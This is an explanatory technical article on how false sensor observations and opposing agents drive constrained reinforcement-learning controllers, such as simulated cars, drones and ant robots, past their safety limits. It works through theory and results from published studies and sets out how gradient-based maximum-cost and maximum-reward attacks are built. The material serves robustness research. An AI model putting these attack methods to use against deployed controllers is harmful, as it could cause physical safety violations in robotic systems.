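# How adversarial observations and opponents push constrained reinforcement-learning policies into unsafe behavior

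## Constrained policies and the two ways an adversary reaches them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. When some mistakes are unacceptable, researchers often add a cost that counts safety violations, and train the program to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost under a limit. This is called constrained, or safe, reinforcement learning. The trained program can stay under the limit in ordinary tests but exceed it when someone tampers with its sensor readings, or when another agent in the same environment tries to provoke mistakes.

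### What a constrained policy optimizes

At each step, the program, or agent, receives an observation of the environment's state $s$, such as a robot's position, velocities and joint angles. A learned rule, called the agent's policy $\pi$, turns the observation into an action $a$. The policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability $\pi(a|s)$ for each possible action. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$ and returns a reward $r$ and a cost $c$. When nobody interferes, the observation is the same as the state, so the notation uses one symbol for both.

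States, actions, transition probabilities and a reward together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), "Markov" meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds the cost and a threshold $\kappa$. In the notation of Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, the task is

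$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \kappa, \qquad V_f^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f_t\Big],\; f\in\{r,c\}.$$

$V_r^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward, and $V_c^\pi$ is its expected total cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps a little less weight.

Training algorithms often learn a more detailed estimate as well. The critic $Q_c(s,a)$ predicts the future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, and $Q_r(s,a)$ does the same for reward. The algorithm adjusts each prediction to match the cost or reward observed in one step plus the discounted prediction for the next step. Both a trainer and an attacker can use a good cost critic to identify which actions are dangerous in which states.

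A designer can state a limit on violations before training. The alternative is to drop the constraint and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out the right penalty in advance. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Critics of the constrained approach point out that somebody still has to write the cost function and may write it badly. However, attacks on constrained policies can work even when the cost function captures exactly what its designer meant.

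### The Run and Circle tasks

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) describes an open-source set of simulated robot tasks. Much of the evidence on observation attacks comes from two of these tasks, Run and Circle. The robots are a rolling ball, a four-wheeled car, a four-rotor drone and a four-legged "ant".

In Run, the robot travels down an avenue between two boundary lines. Its reward at each step is how much closer it has moved to a distant target, plus a term specific to the robot, so running faster earns more reward. Each step outside the lines adds 1 to the cost, and each step above a speed limit adds another 1. The boundaries aren't solid, so crossing one has no effect except the added cost.

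In Circle, the robot earns reward for moving around a circle of radius $R$:

$$r = \frac{x v_y - y v_x}{1+\left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-R\right|} + r_{\text{robot}}, \qquad c = 1 \text{ if } |x| > x_{\lim}, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The numerator grows with speed around the center, and the denominator grows with distance from the circle. The safe strip is narrower than the circle ($x_{\lim}<R$), so the highest-reward path leaves the strip on both sides, and a safe robot has to skip those parts of the path.

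Liu and colleagues ran these tasks in episodes of 100 to 300 steps with a cost limit of 5. In Circle, an episode cost of 5 means the agent spent five of 300 steps outside the strip, and a cost of 150 means it spent half the episode there. In Run, a single step can add 2. The total doesn't measure severity, since a step just over the line adds the same cost as one far beyond it. Published episode costs are normally undiscounted sums, although the formal definition includes a discount.

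When Gronauer trained the car with an algorithm that ignores cost, it incurred 19.4 times the permitted cost in Run and 5.5 times in Circle. A constrained version of the same algorithm stayed within the limit on both tasks and kept 23% of the reward in Run and 76% in Circle. Both tasks therefore have policies that earn more reward than the safe one but break the limit. Liu and colleagues call these tempting policies. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) places Run and Circle at the simpler end of its eight test tasks, so neither is hard by current standards.

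### A price on violations that rises and falls

The usual victim in attack experiments has learned its policy by a Lagrangian method. The method folds the constraint into a single expression with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi-\kappa).$$

The multiplier sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with the multiplier fixed and changing the multiplier in proportion to $V_c^\pi-\kappa$, the average cost minus the limit. If the limit is 5, the average cost is 45 and the proportionality constant is 0.01, the next update adds 0.4 to the multiplier. The multiplier keeps rising while the average is above 5, even if the average is already falling, and it decreases only once the average is below 5.

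That delay makes the cost oscillate around its limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it peaks just as the violation ends. Cost then falls below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and cost rises above the limit again. They damped these oscillations with a method from control engineering, making the multiplier also depend on the size of the current violation and how fast it is growing.

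PPO-Lagrangian adds the multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm that restricts how far one update can move the policy. Ray and colleagues tested it on 18 simulated environments, where it kept 24% of plain PPO's reward and 2.6% of its cost in excess of the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that recalculates the penalty at every update, kept 78% of the reward but 59% of the excess cost. The multiplier method is still a common baseline, though *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that its penalty can be hard to tune. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) rates it a dependable baseline with limitations, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) includes it among the methods it tries to outperform. Liu and colleagues attacked PPO-Lagrangian policies that used the damped multiplier of Stooke and colleagues. Without an attack,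 those policies had almost no violations.

### Altering the input, or acting in the world

An observation adversary is a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, before the policy receives it. The agent then draws its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, a combination written $\pi\circ\nu$, while the environment still evolves from the true $s$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this setting in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* and illustrated it with a car that plans its route from GPS. If the coordinates are wrong, a route that would be safe from the reported position may lead the car into a wall from its real one. Cost also depends on what really happens. If an attacker makes the robot in the Run task appear slower than it is, it may speed up past the limit, and every step above the limit adds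 to the cost. $\nu$ can also represent the worst error that a sensor could make without anyone tampering with it.

An attacker often can't tamper with the victim's sensor data. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) gives the example of driving, where pedestrians and other drivers can change what a car's camera sees only by moving about, and can't make a building disappear. An acting adversary is a second player, so the next state depends on both players' actions, $T(s, a_{\text{adv}}, a_{\text{vic}})$. It can physically obstruct the victim, or it can put itself in positions that the victim's policy handles badly, as the adversaries in that paper did against simulated humanoid players. Because the victim's observations are accurate, tamper-proof sensors would not stop an acting adversary, though they would stop an observation adversary.

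The difference also matters when the victim can learn. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, observed that a victim training against a fixed acting adversary still faces an ordinary MDP, because the adversary is part of the environment. Against a fixed observation adversary, the victim faces a harder, partially observable problem. Two different true states can produce the same reading, and the victim may need to remember earlier readings to tell them apart.

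### Why a frozen victim is an ordinary learning problem

Deployed policies usually don't learn. Gleave and colleagues note that in safety-critical systems it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Freezing also makes the attacker's work simpler, because a victim that never adapts can be treated as a fixed part of the environment.

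For an observation adversary, the "action" is the false observation $\tilde s$ that it shows. The victim responds according to its fixed policy and the world moves on, so from the attacker's side the transition probabilities are

$$\hat p(s'|s,\tilde s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\tilde s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

The attacker chooses its own reward. Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the negative of the victim's reward, while Liu and colleagues used the victim's cost in one attack and its reward in another. A large penalty rules out false observations that the attacker isn't allowed to use. For an adversary that acts in the environment, drawing the victim's action from its frozen policy and substituting it into $T(s,a_{\text{adv}},a_{\text{vic}})$ leaves a one-player game.

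In both cases the attacker has an ordinary MDP to solve, so standard results about MDPs apply. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that an optimal observation adversary exists and can be deterministic, meaning that it maps each true state to one fixed false observation. The attacker can search for this adversary with standard reinforcement learning by running the victim repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues showed the idea in a small grid world, where the adversary could shift the agent's reported position by one cell. Undisturbed, the agent went straight to its goal, but under the learned adversary it kept stepping into traps. The agent followed an exact table of what to do in each cell, with no neural network, so the well-known sensitivity of networks to small input changes can't explain the failure. Its policy was the best available for accurate readings but worked badly when they were false.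 In larger problems, the adversary needs a neural network and finds only an approximate worst case.

### Budgets and access

An observation adversary that could report anything at all would make the problem trivial, so researchers give it a perturbation budget. Usually this is a ball around the true state,

$$B^\epsilon(s)=\{\tilde s : \|\tilde s-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon\},$$

which lets the attacker change every coordinate of the observation by up to $\epsilon$, all at once and afresh at each step. Liu and colleagues used $\epsilon=0.05$ for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. These figures are in the units of the observation, so they mean little for a system that scales its sensors differently. An acting adversary has no $\epsilon$. Its body, its permitted moves and the physics of the environment are what restrain it, and there is no common scale on which to compare the strength of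 the two sorts of attack.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the victim, regardless of their budget. A white-box attacker has the victim's internal parameters and can compute gradients to find which small change to the observation would most increase the predicted cost. A black-box attacker sees only the victim's behavior. Gleave and colleagues let their attacker query the victim's actions without limit but gave it no weights or activations, and Zhang and colleagues' learned observation adversary also needs no gradients from the victim. Even in the black-box setting, unlimited trials require a copy of the victim and somewhere to run it, which an attacker facing a single deployed machine may not have.

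### Limits on average and limits under attack

The CMDP limit applies to the average cost over episodes. If nine episodes in ten have no cost and the tenth has a cost of 50, the average is 5, and the policy satisfies a limit of 5. Ray and colleagues list stricter alternatives, which limit the probability of a high-cost episode, the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes, or the expected cost in each state. *SB-TRPO* sets the cost limit of its comparison methods to zero. Since costs are never negative, an average of zero means that episodes with any cost have probability zero.

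Even a limit of zero, though, only covers what happens when the world behaves as it did in training. Protection against an observation adversary requires something else:

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}\le\kappa \quad\text{for every } \nu \text{ within the budget.}$$

This condition still averages over chance events, but it must hold under the worst attacker as well as with no attacker. A policy can meet the zero limit in training and still violate this condition, because the readings that mislead it hardly ever came up in training. The condition is also much harder to check. Averaging over enough ordinary episodes gives a fair estimate of $V_c^\pi$, whereas running one attack estimates only a lower bound on the worst case, which a stronger attack may raise.

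## Why the best constrained policy is easy to push over its limit

False observations can push a constrained policy over its limit partly because neural networks often react strongly to small changes in their input. Liu and colleagues proposed another reason, which comes from the constrained problem itself and would apply even if the policy were a lookup table. When breaking the limit would bring more reward, the safe policy with the highest reward uses up everything the limit allows, which leaves no margin when an attacker interferes. This explains why a small error can be enough to break the limit, but not why the violations are so large. Most of the trained policies they attacked also had costs well below the limit.

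### Tempting policies

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies available to the designer. A policy is feasible if $V_c^\pi\le\kappa$, and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the feasible policy with the highest reward. A policy is tempting if $V_r^\pi>V_r^{\pi^*}$, and a problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy.

Every tempting policy violates the constraint because it earns more reward than $\pi^*$, which by definition earns the most reward of any policy that keeps its cost within $\kappa$.

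The proof uses only the definitions, so it holds in any environment. If false observations make an optimal victim earn more reward, the victim must be breaking its limit. An attacker can therefore cause harm indirectly, by raising the victim's reward, without knowing the cost function.

The proof requires the victim to be optimal and its behavior under attack, $\pi\circ\nu$, to belong to $\Pi$. A trained victim usually earns somewhat less than the best safe policy could, so an attack may raise its reward a little without causing any violation. If $\Pi$ contains only the policies that one particular neural network can represent, $\pi\circ\nu$ may fall outside it.

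A result about the Lagrangian method adds a quantity to this argument. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a general class of policies, maximizing reward minus a price on cost gives the same best value as the constrained problem, provided the price $\lambda^*$ is right. It follows that for every policy in the class

$$V_r^\pi-\lambda^*(V_c^\pi-\kappa)\le V_r^{\pi^*}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_c^\pi-\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{V_r^\pi-V_r^{\pi^*}}{\lambda^*}.$$

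If the optimal Lagrange multiplier is 2 units of reward per unit of cost, a policy that earns 10 more reward than the best safe one must exceed the cost limit by at least 5. For neural networks, the equality between the optimal values of the constrained problem and its dual holds only approximately, and only if the network is flexible enough. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can solve the problem in practice.

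The threshold determines whether a problem is tempting. If $\kappa$ is higher than any total cost the agent could incur, every policy is feasible, and ordinary reinforcement learning is enough. Benchmark designers choose thresholds low enough to rule out some policies. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks, for example, assign a cost of 1 whenever a simulated robot exceeds half the maximum speed it had reached after its training converged. In all 16 of Gronauer's environments, an algorithm that ignored cost earned more reward than every constrained method and exceeded the limit by a factor of 2.5 to 39.

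### The boundary lemma

Liu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly $\kappa$. They assume that the optimal policy has a lower expected cost, then construct a better policy, which contradicts its optimality.

Take a limit of 5. Suppose the best safe policy has an average cost of 2 and a reward of 500, and a tempting policy has a cost of 45 and a reward of 600. Before each episode, flip a biased coin. With probability $\alpha$, follow the tempting policy for the whole episode, and otherwise follow the safe one. Choose

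$$\alpha=\frac{\kappa-V_c^{\pi^*}}{V_c^{\text{tempting}}-V_c^{\pi^*}}=\frac{5-2}{45-2}\approx 0.07.$$

The mixture has an average cost of exactly 5, so it is feasible. Its average reward is about 507, so the supposedly optimal policy was not optimal. The same construction works whenever the best safe policy has an average cost below the limit.

The agent has to remember the coin flip until the episode ends. A policy that sees only the current state can't, so the lemma assumes a larger class of policies with an extra variable to store the result. Liu and colleagues remark that most environments don't need this larger class, because if some policies have a cost below $\kappa$ and others above it, there will usually be one with a cost of exactly $\kappa$. That isn't quite enough, since the policy at the limit might get less reward than one below it. For example, if a robot's network can produce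 an efficient walk or an efficient gallop, but only clumsy gaits in between, the best safe policy may be the walk, with a cost below $\kappa$.

The equality also holds only in expectation. The mixed policy above has an average cost of 2 in 93% of episodes and 45 in the other 7%, and it may never have an episode with a cost of 5. A robot whose policy is exactly at the limit may therefore spend most of its time far from danger. If $\kappa=0$, the lemma only means that the optimal policy never violates the constraint.

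Lagrangian training pushes policies toward the limit, as the lemma describes, because its multiplier shrinks whenever the average cost is below the limit. In the Circle tasks of Gronauer's benchmark, four constrained methods on four robots produced 16 policies, and 15 of them had average costs between 0.89 and 1.03 times the limit. The selection of results contributed to this, because Gronauer reported the training settings with the highest reward among those that met the limit, and such settings tend to have costs close to it. Costs in the Run tasks were much more scattered, from 0.30 to 5.72 times the limit.

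If a policy's expected cost is exactly $\kappa$, any increase breaks the constraint. But the lemma doesn't show how much a small false observation can raise that cost.

### A car that reads its speed too low

In the Run task, a small error can cause a violation at every step. According to Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, a step costs 1 if the simulated car is outside its corridor or its speed is above 1.5, in the simulator's units. In a simplified version with no corridor, a reward equal to speed and no violations allowed, the best policy drives at exactly 1.5. It accelerates when the speed reading is below 1.5 and brakes when the reading is above 1.5.

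An attacker now subtracts 0.05 from every reading, the largest perturbation that Liu and colleagues allowed for the car. At a true speed of 1.5, the car reads 1.45, so it accelerates. It stops accelerating when the reading reaches 1.5, at a true speed of 1.55, and from then on it violates the limit at every step. Over a 200-step episode, the cost goes from 0 to about 200. The reward rises by about 3% because the car is going faster.

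Speeding up is the right response to a reading of 1.45, and even a policy that responds weakly to the reading will exceed the limit. Suppose that at each step the policy changes the car's speed by $k$ times the difference between 1.5 and the reading, with $k$ between 0 and 1. The true speed then moves a fraction $k$ of the remaining way toward 1.55 at each step, so it passes 1.5 on the first step, however small $k$ is. With a smaller $k$, the car takes longer to reach 1.55 but violates the limit on just as many steps. With friction, a policy with a small $k$ would settle somewhat below 1.55, though still above 1.5.

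Random errors of the same size would do less damage, because they would make the car too slow about as often as too fast. The attacker's error always points the same way, and the policy adjusts the car's speed in that direction.

The cost ignores severity, so a car that is 3% too fast throughout the episode gets the highest possible cost. This may overstate the danger. If the real danger grew with the excess speed, this attack would be minor.

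### How much an attack can add

To limit the possible damage, Liu and colleagues start from how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change when the observation changes:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big[\pi(\cdot|s'),\pi(\cdot|s)\big]\le L\,\|s'-s\|.$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when no action has a positive probability in both. $L$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant, and a large $L$ allows a small change in the observation to produce very different actions.

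Suppose the attacker falsifies the observation in one state $s$ and then leaves the policy alone. The resulting increase in expected cost is at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_sC_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $C_m$ is the highest cost of a single step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $p_s$ is the chance that the next state will be unsafe if the agent takes the most dangerous action available. The factor $2L\epsilon$ is the most that the attack can change the action probabilities in total. The bracket bounds the expected cost of any action, which is at most $p_sC_m$ on the next step and at most $\gamma C_m/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards, the discounted total if every later step incurs the maximum cost.

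With $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.05$, $\gamma=0.99$, $C_m=1$ and $p_s=0.1$, the bound is

$$2\times0.05\times(0.1+99)\approx 9.9.$$

Nearly all of this bound comes from the 99, so changing $p_s$ from 0 to 1 raises it only from 9.9 to 10. Liu and colleagues take the $p_s$ term as a sign that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the bound hardly supports it, because the other term already assumes that one bad action can lead to violations at every later step.

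Let $\Delta$ be the value of this one-step bound in the most exposed state, the one with the largest $p_s$. If the attacker interferes at every step, the bound for a feasible policy becomes

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}\le\kappa+\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Dividing $\Delta$ by $1-\gamma$ adds up the effect of repeated attacks. The second term in the bracket corrects for the attack leading the victim into states it wouldn't otherwise visit. If 0.1 is also the largest value of $p_s$ in any state, the same numbers give a bound of about $\kappa+20{,}600$. But the discounted total cost can't exceed $C_m/(1-\gamma)=100$ under any policy, so this bound is uninformative. If $L\epsilon$ is 0.001 instead of 0.05, the bound is about $\kappa+28$, which is low enough to rule out some possible costs.

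Part of the looseness comes from the derivation. A classical identity, the performance difference lemma, gives a simpler bound. As stated in *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training constrained policies, it says that for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$

$$V_c^{\pi'}-V_c^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The advantage $A_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the extra cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to $\pi$. The average is over $d_{\pi'}$, the distribution of states that the new policy visits. If $\pi'$ is the victim under attack, those states already include the ones the attack leads it into, so no separate correction is needed. The total increase is at most the worst one-step increase divided by $1-\gamma$. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends both original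 bounds to teams, and for a single agent its correction term is half as large as the original one.

The table gives the largest increase in cost that each bound allows, with the other values unchanged. The possible total is still 100.

| $L\epsilon$ | One attacked step | Every step, Liu and colleagues | Every step, performance difference lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.9 | 20,600 | 991 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 983 | 198 |
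| 0.001 | 0.2 | 28 | 20 |

Even the simpler bound falls below 100 only when $L\epsilon$ is less than about 0.005, so for a budget of 0.05, $L$ must be at most 0.1. A policy with so small an $L$ could shift no more than a tenth of its probability from some actions to others if the speed reading rose from 0.5 to 1.5, so a car using it could hardly obey a speed limit.

Total variation distance also ignores how similar two actions are. If a deterministic policy sets the throttle to 0.50 for one observation and 0.51 for another, the distance between the two action distributions is 1, the maximum. The bounds therefore don't cover a deterministic policy whose action varies smoothly with the observation, because it has no finite $L$. The policies that Liu and colleagues attacked are covered because they sampled actions from a Gaussian, but $L$ grows as the Gaussian narrows.

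Liu and colleagues call their bound tight because the added term vanishes when the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ or the policy's sensitivity $L$ is zero. The same is true of any added term with $L\epsilon$ as a factor, including one a thousand times larger. The bounds are valid, and they correctly show that both sensitivity and budget matter, but they can't be used to predict how much damage an attack will do to a policy that responds usefully to its observations.

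### Victims that were not at the limit

If the boundary lemma were the whole explanation, vulnerable policies should have clean costs close to $\kappa$. Liu and colleagues trained six kinds of victim with a limit of 5, and their average costs without an attack were:

| Robot | Run | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.16 | 1.32 |
| Drone | 0.00 | 4.55 |
| Ant | 1.30 | 4.47 |

Only two of the six policies were near the limit in ordinary tests. Under attack, all six exceeded it several times over, including the drone in the Run task, which had no violations in ordinary tests. This doesn't contradict the lemma, which describes the optimal policy, because these policies weren't optimal. But being at the limit in expectation can't explain why the other four failed.

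The victim's room below the limit also couldn't have mattered much to an attack of that size. A victim with a clean cost of 0 has 5 units more room than one with a clean cost of 5, but an attack that adds 50 puts both far over the limit. In the episodic bound, $\kappa$ is likewise only a starting amount, and the victim's actual clean cost could replace it. The lemma matters most for weak attacks and ordinary sensor faults, which may increase the cost by less than the room the victim has left.

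A policy can also have a clean cost near zero and still keep only a very small physical margin. Suppose the car's speed varies randomly around its target, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an episode lasts 200 steps. To use its full allowance of 5, the car must exceed 1.5 on 2.5% of steps, which requires a target speed of about 1.480. To have an average cost of 0.16, like the real victim, it needs a target of about 1.468. The lower target reduces the clean cost by a factor of 31, but it is only 0.012 slower.

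If an attacker makes both cars read their speed 0.05 too low, their average speeds rise to about 1.530 and 1.518. The first car then violates the limit on nearly all 200 steps and the second on about 193. These figures rely on an assumed standard deviation, but the same thing happens whenever the cost is all-or-nothing and the ordinary variation is much smaller than the attacker's budget. Once a policy is a few standard deviations below the threshold, its average cost is practically zero and barely depends on how much farther below it is.

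### Policy sensitivity and physical margin

How far an attack can move the victim depends partly on how sharply the policy reacts to its input. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested this by building networks with a Lipschitz bound, a guaranteed limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. In one task, the policy had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. An ordinary network learned a policy with sharp boundaries, where a tiny change in the measured angle or velocity reversed the motor's force. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 had smoother boundaries and scored almost as well without interference, with a reward of −157 compared with −153 for the ordinary network.

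The difference appeared when the measurements were wrong. A small attack on the observations, or a delay of a tenth of a second, kept the ordinary policy from holding the pendulum upright, while the smoother policy held it with minor oscillations. Robustness decreased steadily as the bound increased, and Barbara and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong. Because they changed the policy's sensitivity on purpose, their results are better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of policies that happened to differ. However, neither task had a safety cost, so the experiments show only that sensitivity makes a policy's performance easier to degrade. The claim that it also makes safety violations easier to cause is an inference.

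Reducing sensitivity can lower performance even without an attack, as it did on the pendulum for policies with a bound of 3. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the best policy for that task being abrupt. The best policies for constrained tasks may often be abrupt too. To earn the most reward in the Run task, a car should accelerate hard just below the speed limit and stop accelerating at the limit. A policy that reacts more gradually has to begin slowing down earlier.

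Smoothness can't protect a car that aims for exactly the limit of 1.5, because even the slightest response to a false reading takes it over. Physical margin, the distance between where the policy normally operates and where violations begin, does protect it. If the car aims for 1.45, the same attack brings it only to 1.50, which isn't a violation, though the car loses about 3% of its reward. Fan and colleagues found no violations at moderate attack budgets in some car policies that drove more slowly than the usual victim policies.

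The margin a policy needs depends on more than $\epsilon$. A constant error of 0.05 radians in a robot's heading makes it drift sideways by about one unit for every 20 it travels, unless it uses its position readings to correct its course, and the attacker can alter those readings too. A policy that switches abruptly between actions needs an even larger margin, because one false reading near a switching point can trigger a full-strength action in the wrong direction, and the robot may travel far before it recovers.

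We can't tell from the existing comparison how much each factor contributed to the six victims' failures, because Liu and colleagues used a limit of 5 throughout and their robots differ in physics and task as well as in margin. A cleaner experiment would train one robot repeatedly, varying its margin and the smoothness of its network separately.

A stricter cost limit is an unreliable way to add safety margin. In the car example, reducing the permitted cost from 5 to 0.16 lowered the target speed by only 0.012. Training with a speed limit of 1.45 instead of the real limit of 1.5 would lower it by 0.05.

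## Observation perturbations computed to cause violations

The earliest attacks on learned policies aimed to lower reward. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, altered the images that policies received in four Atari games. They used a method from image classification that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most weakens the network's preferred choice. In many cases, a shift of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 reduced the policy's score by at least half. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, successfully attacked Pong policies in the same way. Later attacks targeted simulated robots, but most still measured success by lost reward. One exception, *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), defined attacks against a safety specification, such as a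 minimum height for a robot's center of mass. Liu and colleagues then studied constrained policies, where reward and cost are separate and an attacker can target either.

### What each attack maximizes

Liu and colleagues compared five attacks with the same perturbation budget. At each step, the attacker picks a false observation $\tilde s$ from the ball $B^\epsilon(s)$ around the true state. The attacks differ only in how they pick it. (Some later attacks, called temporally coupled, also limit how much the false reading can change between steps.)

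The random attack draws $\tilde s$ uniformly from the ball. It shows what ordinary sensor noise of the same size would do.

The maximum action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for the observation that most changes the victim's behavior:

$$\nu_{\text{MAD}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B^\epsilon(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big].$$

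$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are. The victims drew their actions from a Gaussian whose mean $\mu$ depended on the observation and whose standard deviations $\sigma_i$ did not. For such a policy the divergence is

$$\sum_i \frac{\big(\mu_i(\tilde s)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma_i^2},$$

so MAD moves the average action as far as it can, in any direction. It uses neither reward nor cost.

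Adaptive MAD (AMAD) uses the same false observations but only in risky states, where the victim's expected future cost is above a threshold. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that about a tenth of states qualified.

The other two attacks use a critic. The maximum-cost attack picks

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B^\epsilon(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

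and the maximum-reward attack replaces $Q_c$ with $Q_r$. The victim chooses its action from the false observation $\tilde s$, but the critic judges that action in the true state $s$, where its consequences will follow. The maximum-reward attack relies on tempting policies, so it doesn't need the cost function.

To find the best $\tilde s$, the attacker uses gradient ascent through both networks. By the chain rule,

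$$\nabla_{\tilde s}\,Q_c\big(s,\mu(\tilde s)\big)=J_\mu(\tilde s)^{\top}\,\nabla_a Q_c(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu(\tilde s)}.$$

The matrix $J_\mu$ describes how each part of the action responds to each coordinate of the observation, and $\nabla_a Q_c$ describes how the predicted cost responds to the action. If the critic predicts that more throttle will bring more cost, and the policy gives more throttle when the speed reading is lower, the product of the two points toward a lower speed reading. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, moves the observation back inside the ball if it has left, and repeats.

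Both critic attacks are therefore white-box. They also need critics that take an action as input. PPO-Lagrangian doesn't train such critics, so Liu and colleagues trained them separately.

### A greedy attack

The critic $Q_c$ estimates the future cost if the victim takes action $a$ now and sees the true state from then on. The maximum-cost attack therefore picks each false observation as if it were the last, even though the attacker will interfere again at the next step. An attacker who planned ahead might cause no violations for a few steps while steering the robot to a place where later false observations could cause many.

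When the victim's policy is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. If it always reports the true state, the expected cost is the victim's clean cost. In each state, the maximum-cost attack chooses the observation that gives the highest expected cost if the attacker reports the true state from then on. This is one round of policy iteration, an algorithm that repeats such improvements until none remain. A round of policy iteration provably never makes a strategy worse. With an exact critic and a perfect search, the maximum-cost attack therefore can't lower the victim's expected cost, and the maximum-reward attack can't lower its expected reward.

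The true worst case needs the remaining rounds. Its value satisfies

$$V_c^*(s)=\max_{\tilde s\in B^\epsilon(s)}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s),\,s'}\big[c+\gamma V_c^*(s')\big],$$

where $V_c^*$ already includes all future attacks. Liu and colleagues use this worst-case adversary in their proofs but the greedy version in their experiments. They state that a policy which stays within its limit under the maximum-cost attacker is safe against every attacker with the same budget. That is true of the worst-case adversary but not of the greedy attack they ran.

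An adversary trained by reinforcement learning avoids this shortcut because it learns from whole episodes of continuous attack. Zhang and colleagues compared such an adversary with an earlier critic-based attack on two simulated walking robots. The earlier attack left the robots almost stationary, with less than a tenth of their normal reward, while the learned adversary made them run backwards and receive a large negative reward. Both attacks were designed to lower reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much further a learned adversary could raise cost. Liu and colleagues didn't include a learned adversary among their five attacks.

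### Results on six robot tasks

Liu and colleagues attacked PPO-Lagrangian policies for a car, a drone and an ant in the Run and Circle tasks. They trained each policy with five random seeds and ran 50 episodes per attack for each seed. The table gives the average cost per episode, against a limit of 5.

| Task | No attack | Random | MAD | AMAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
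| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

The most striking result is on Car-Run, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. Both critic attacks raised the cost from 0.16 to 184 in a 200-step episode, while the reward rose from 561 to 625. AMAD raised the cost only to 3.7, which is within the cost limit.

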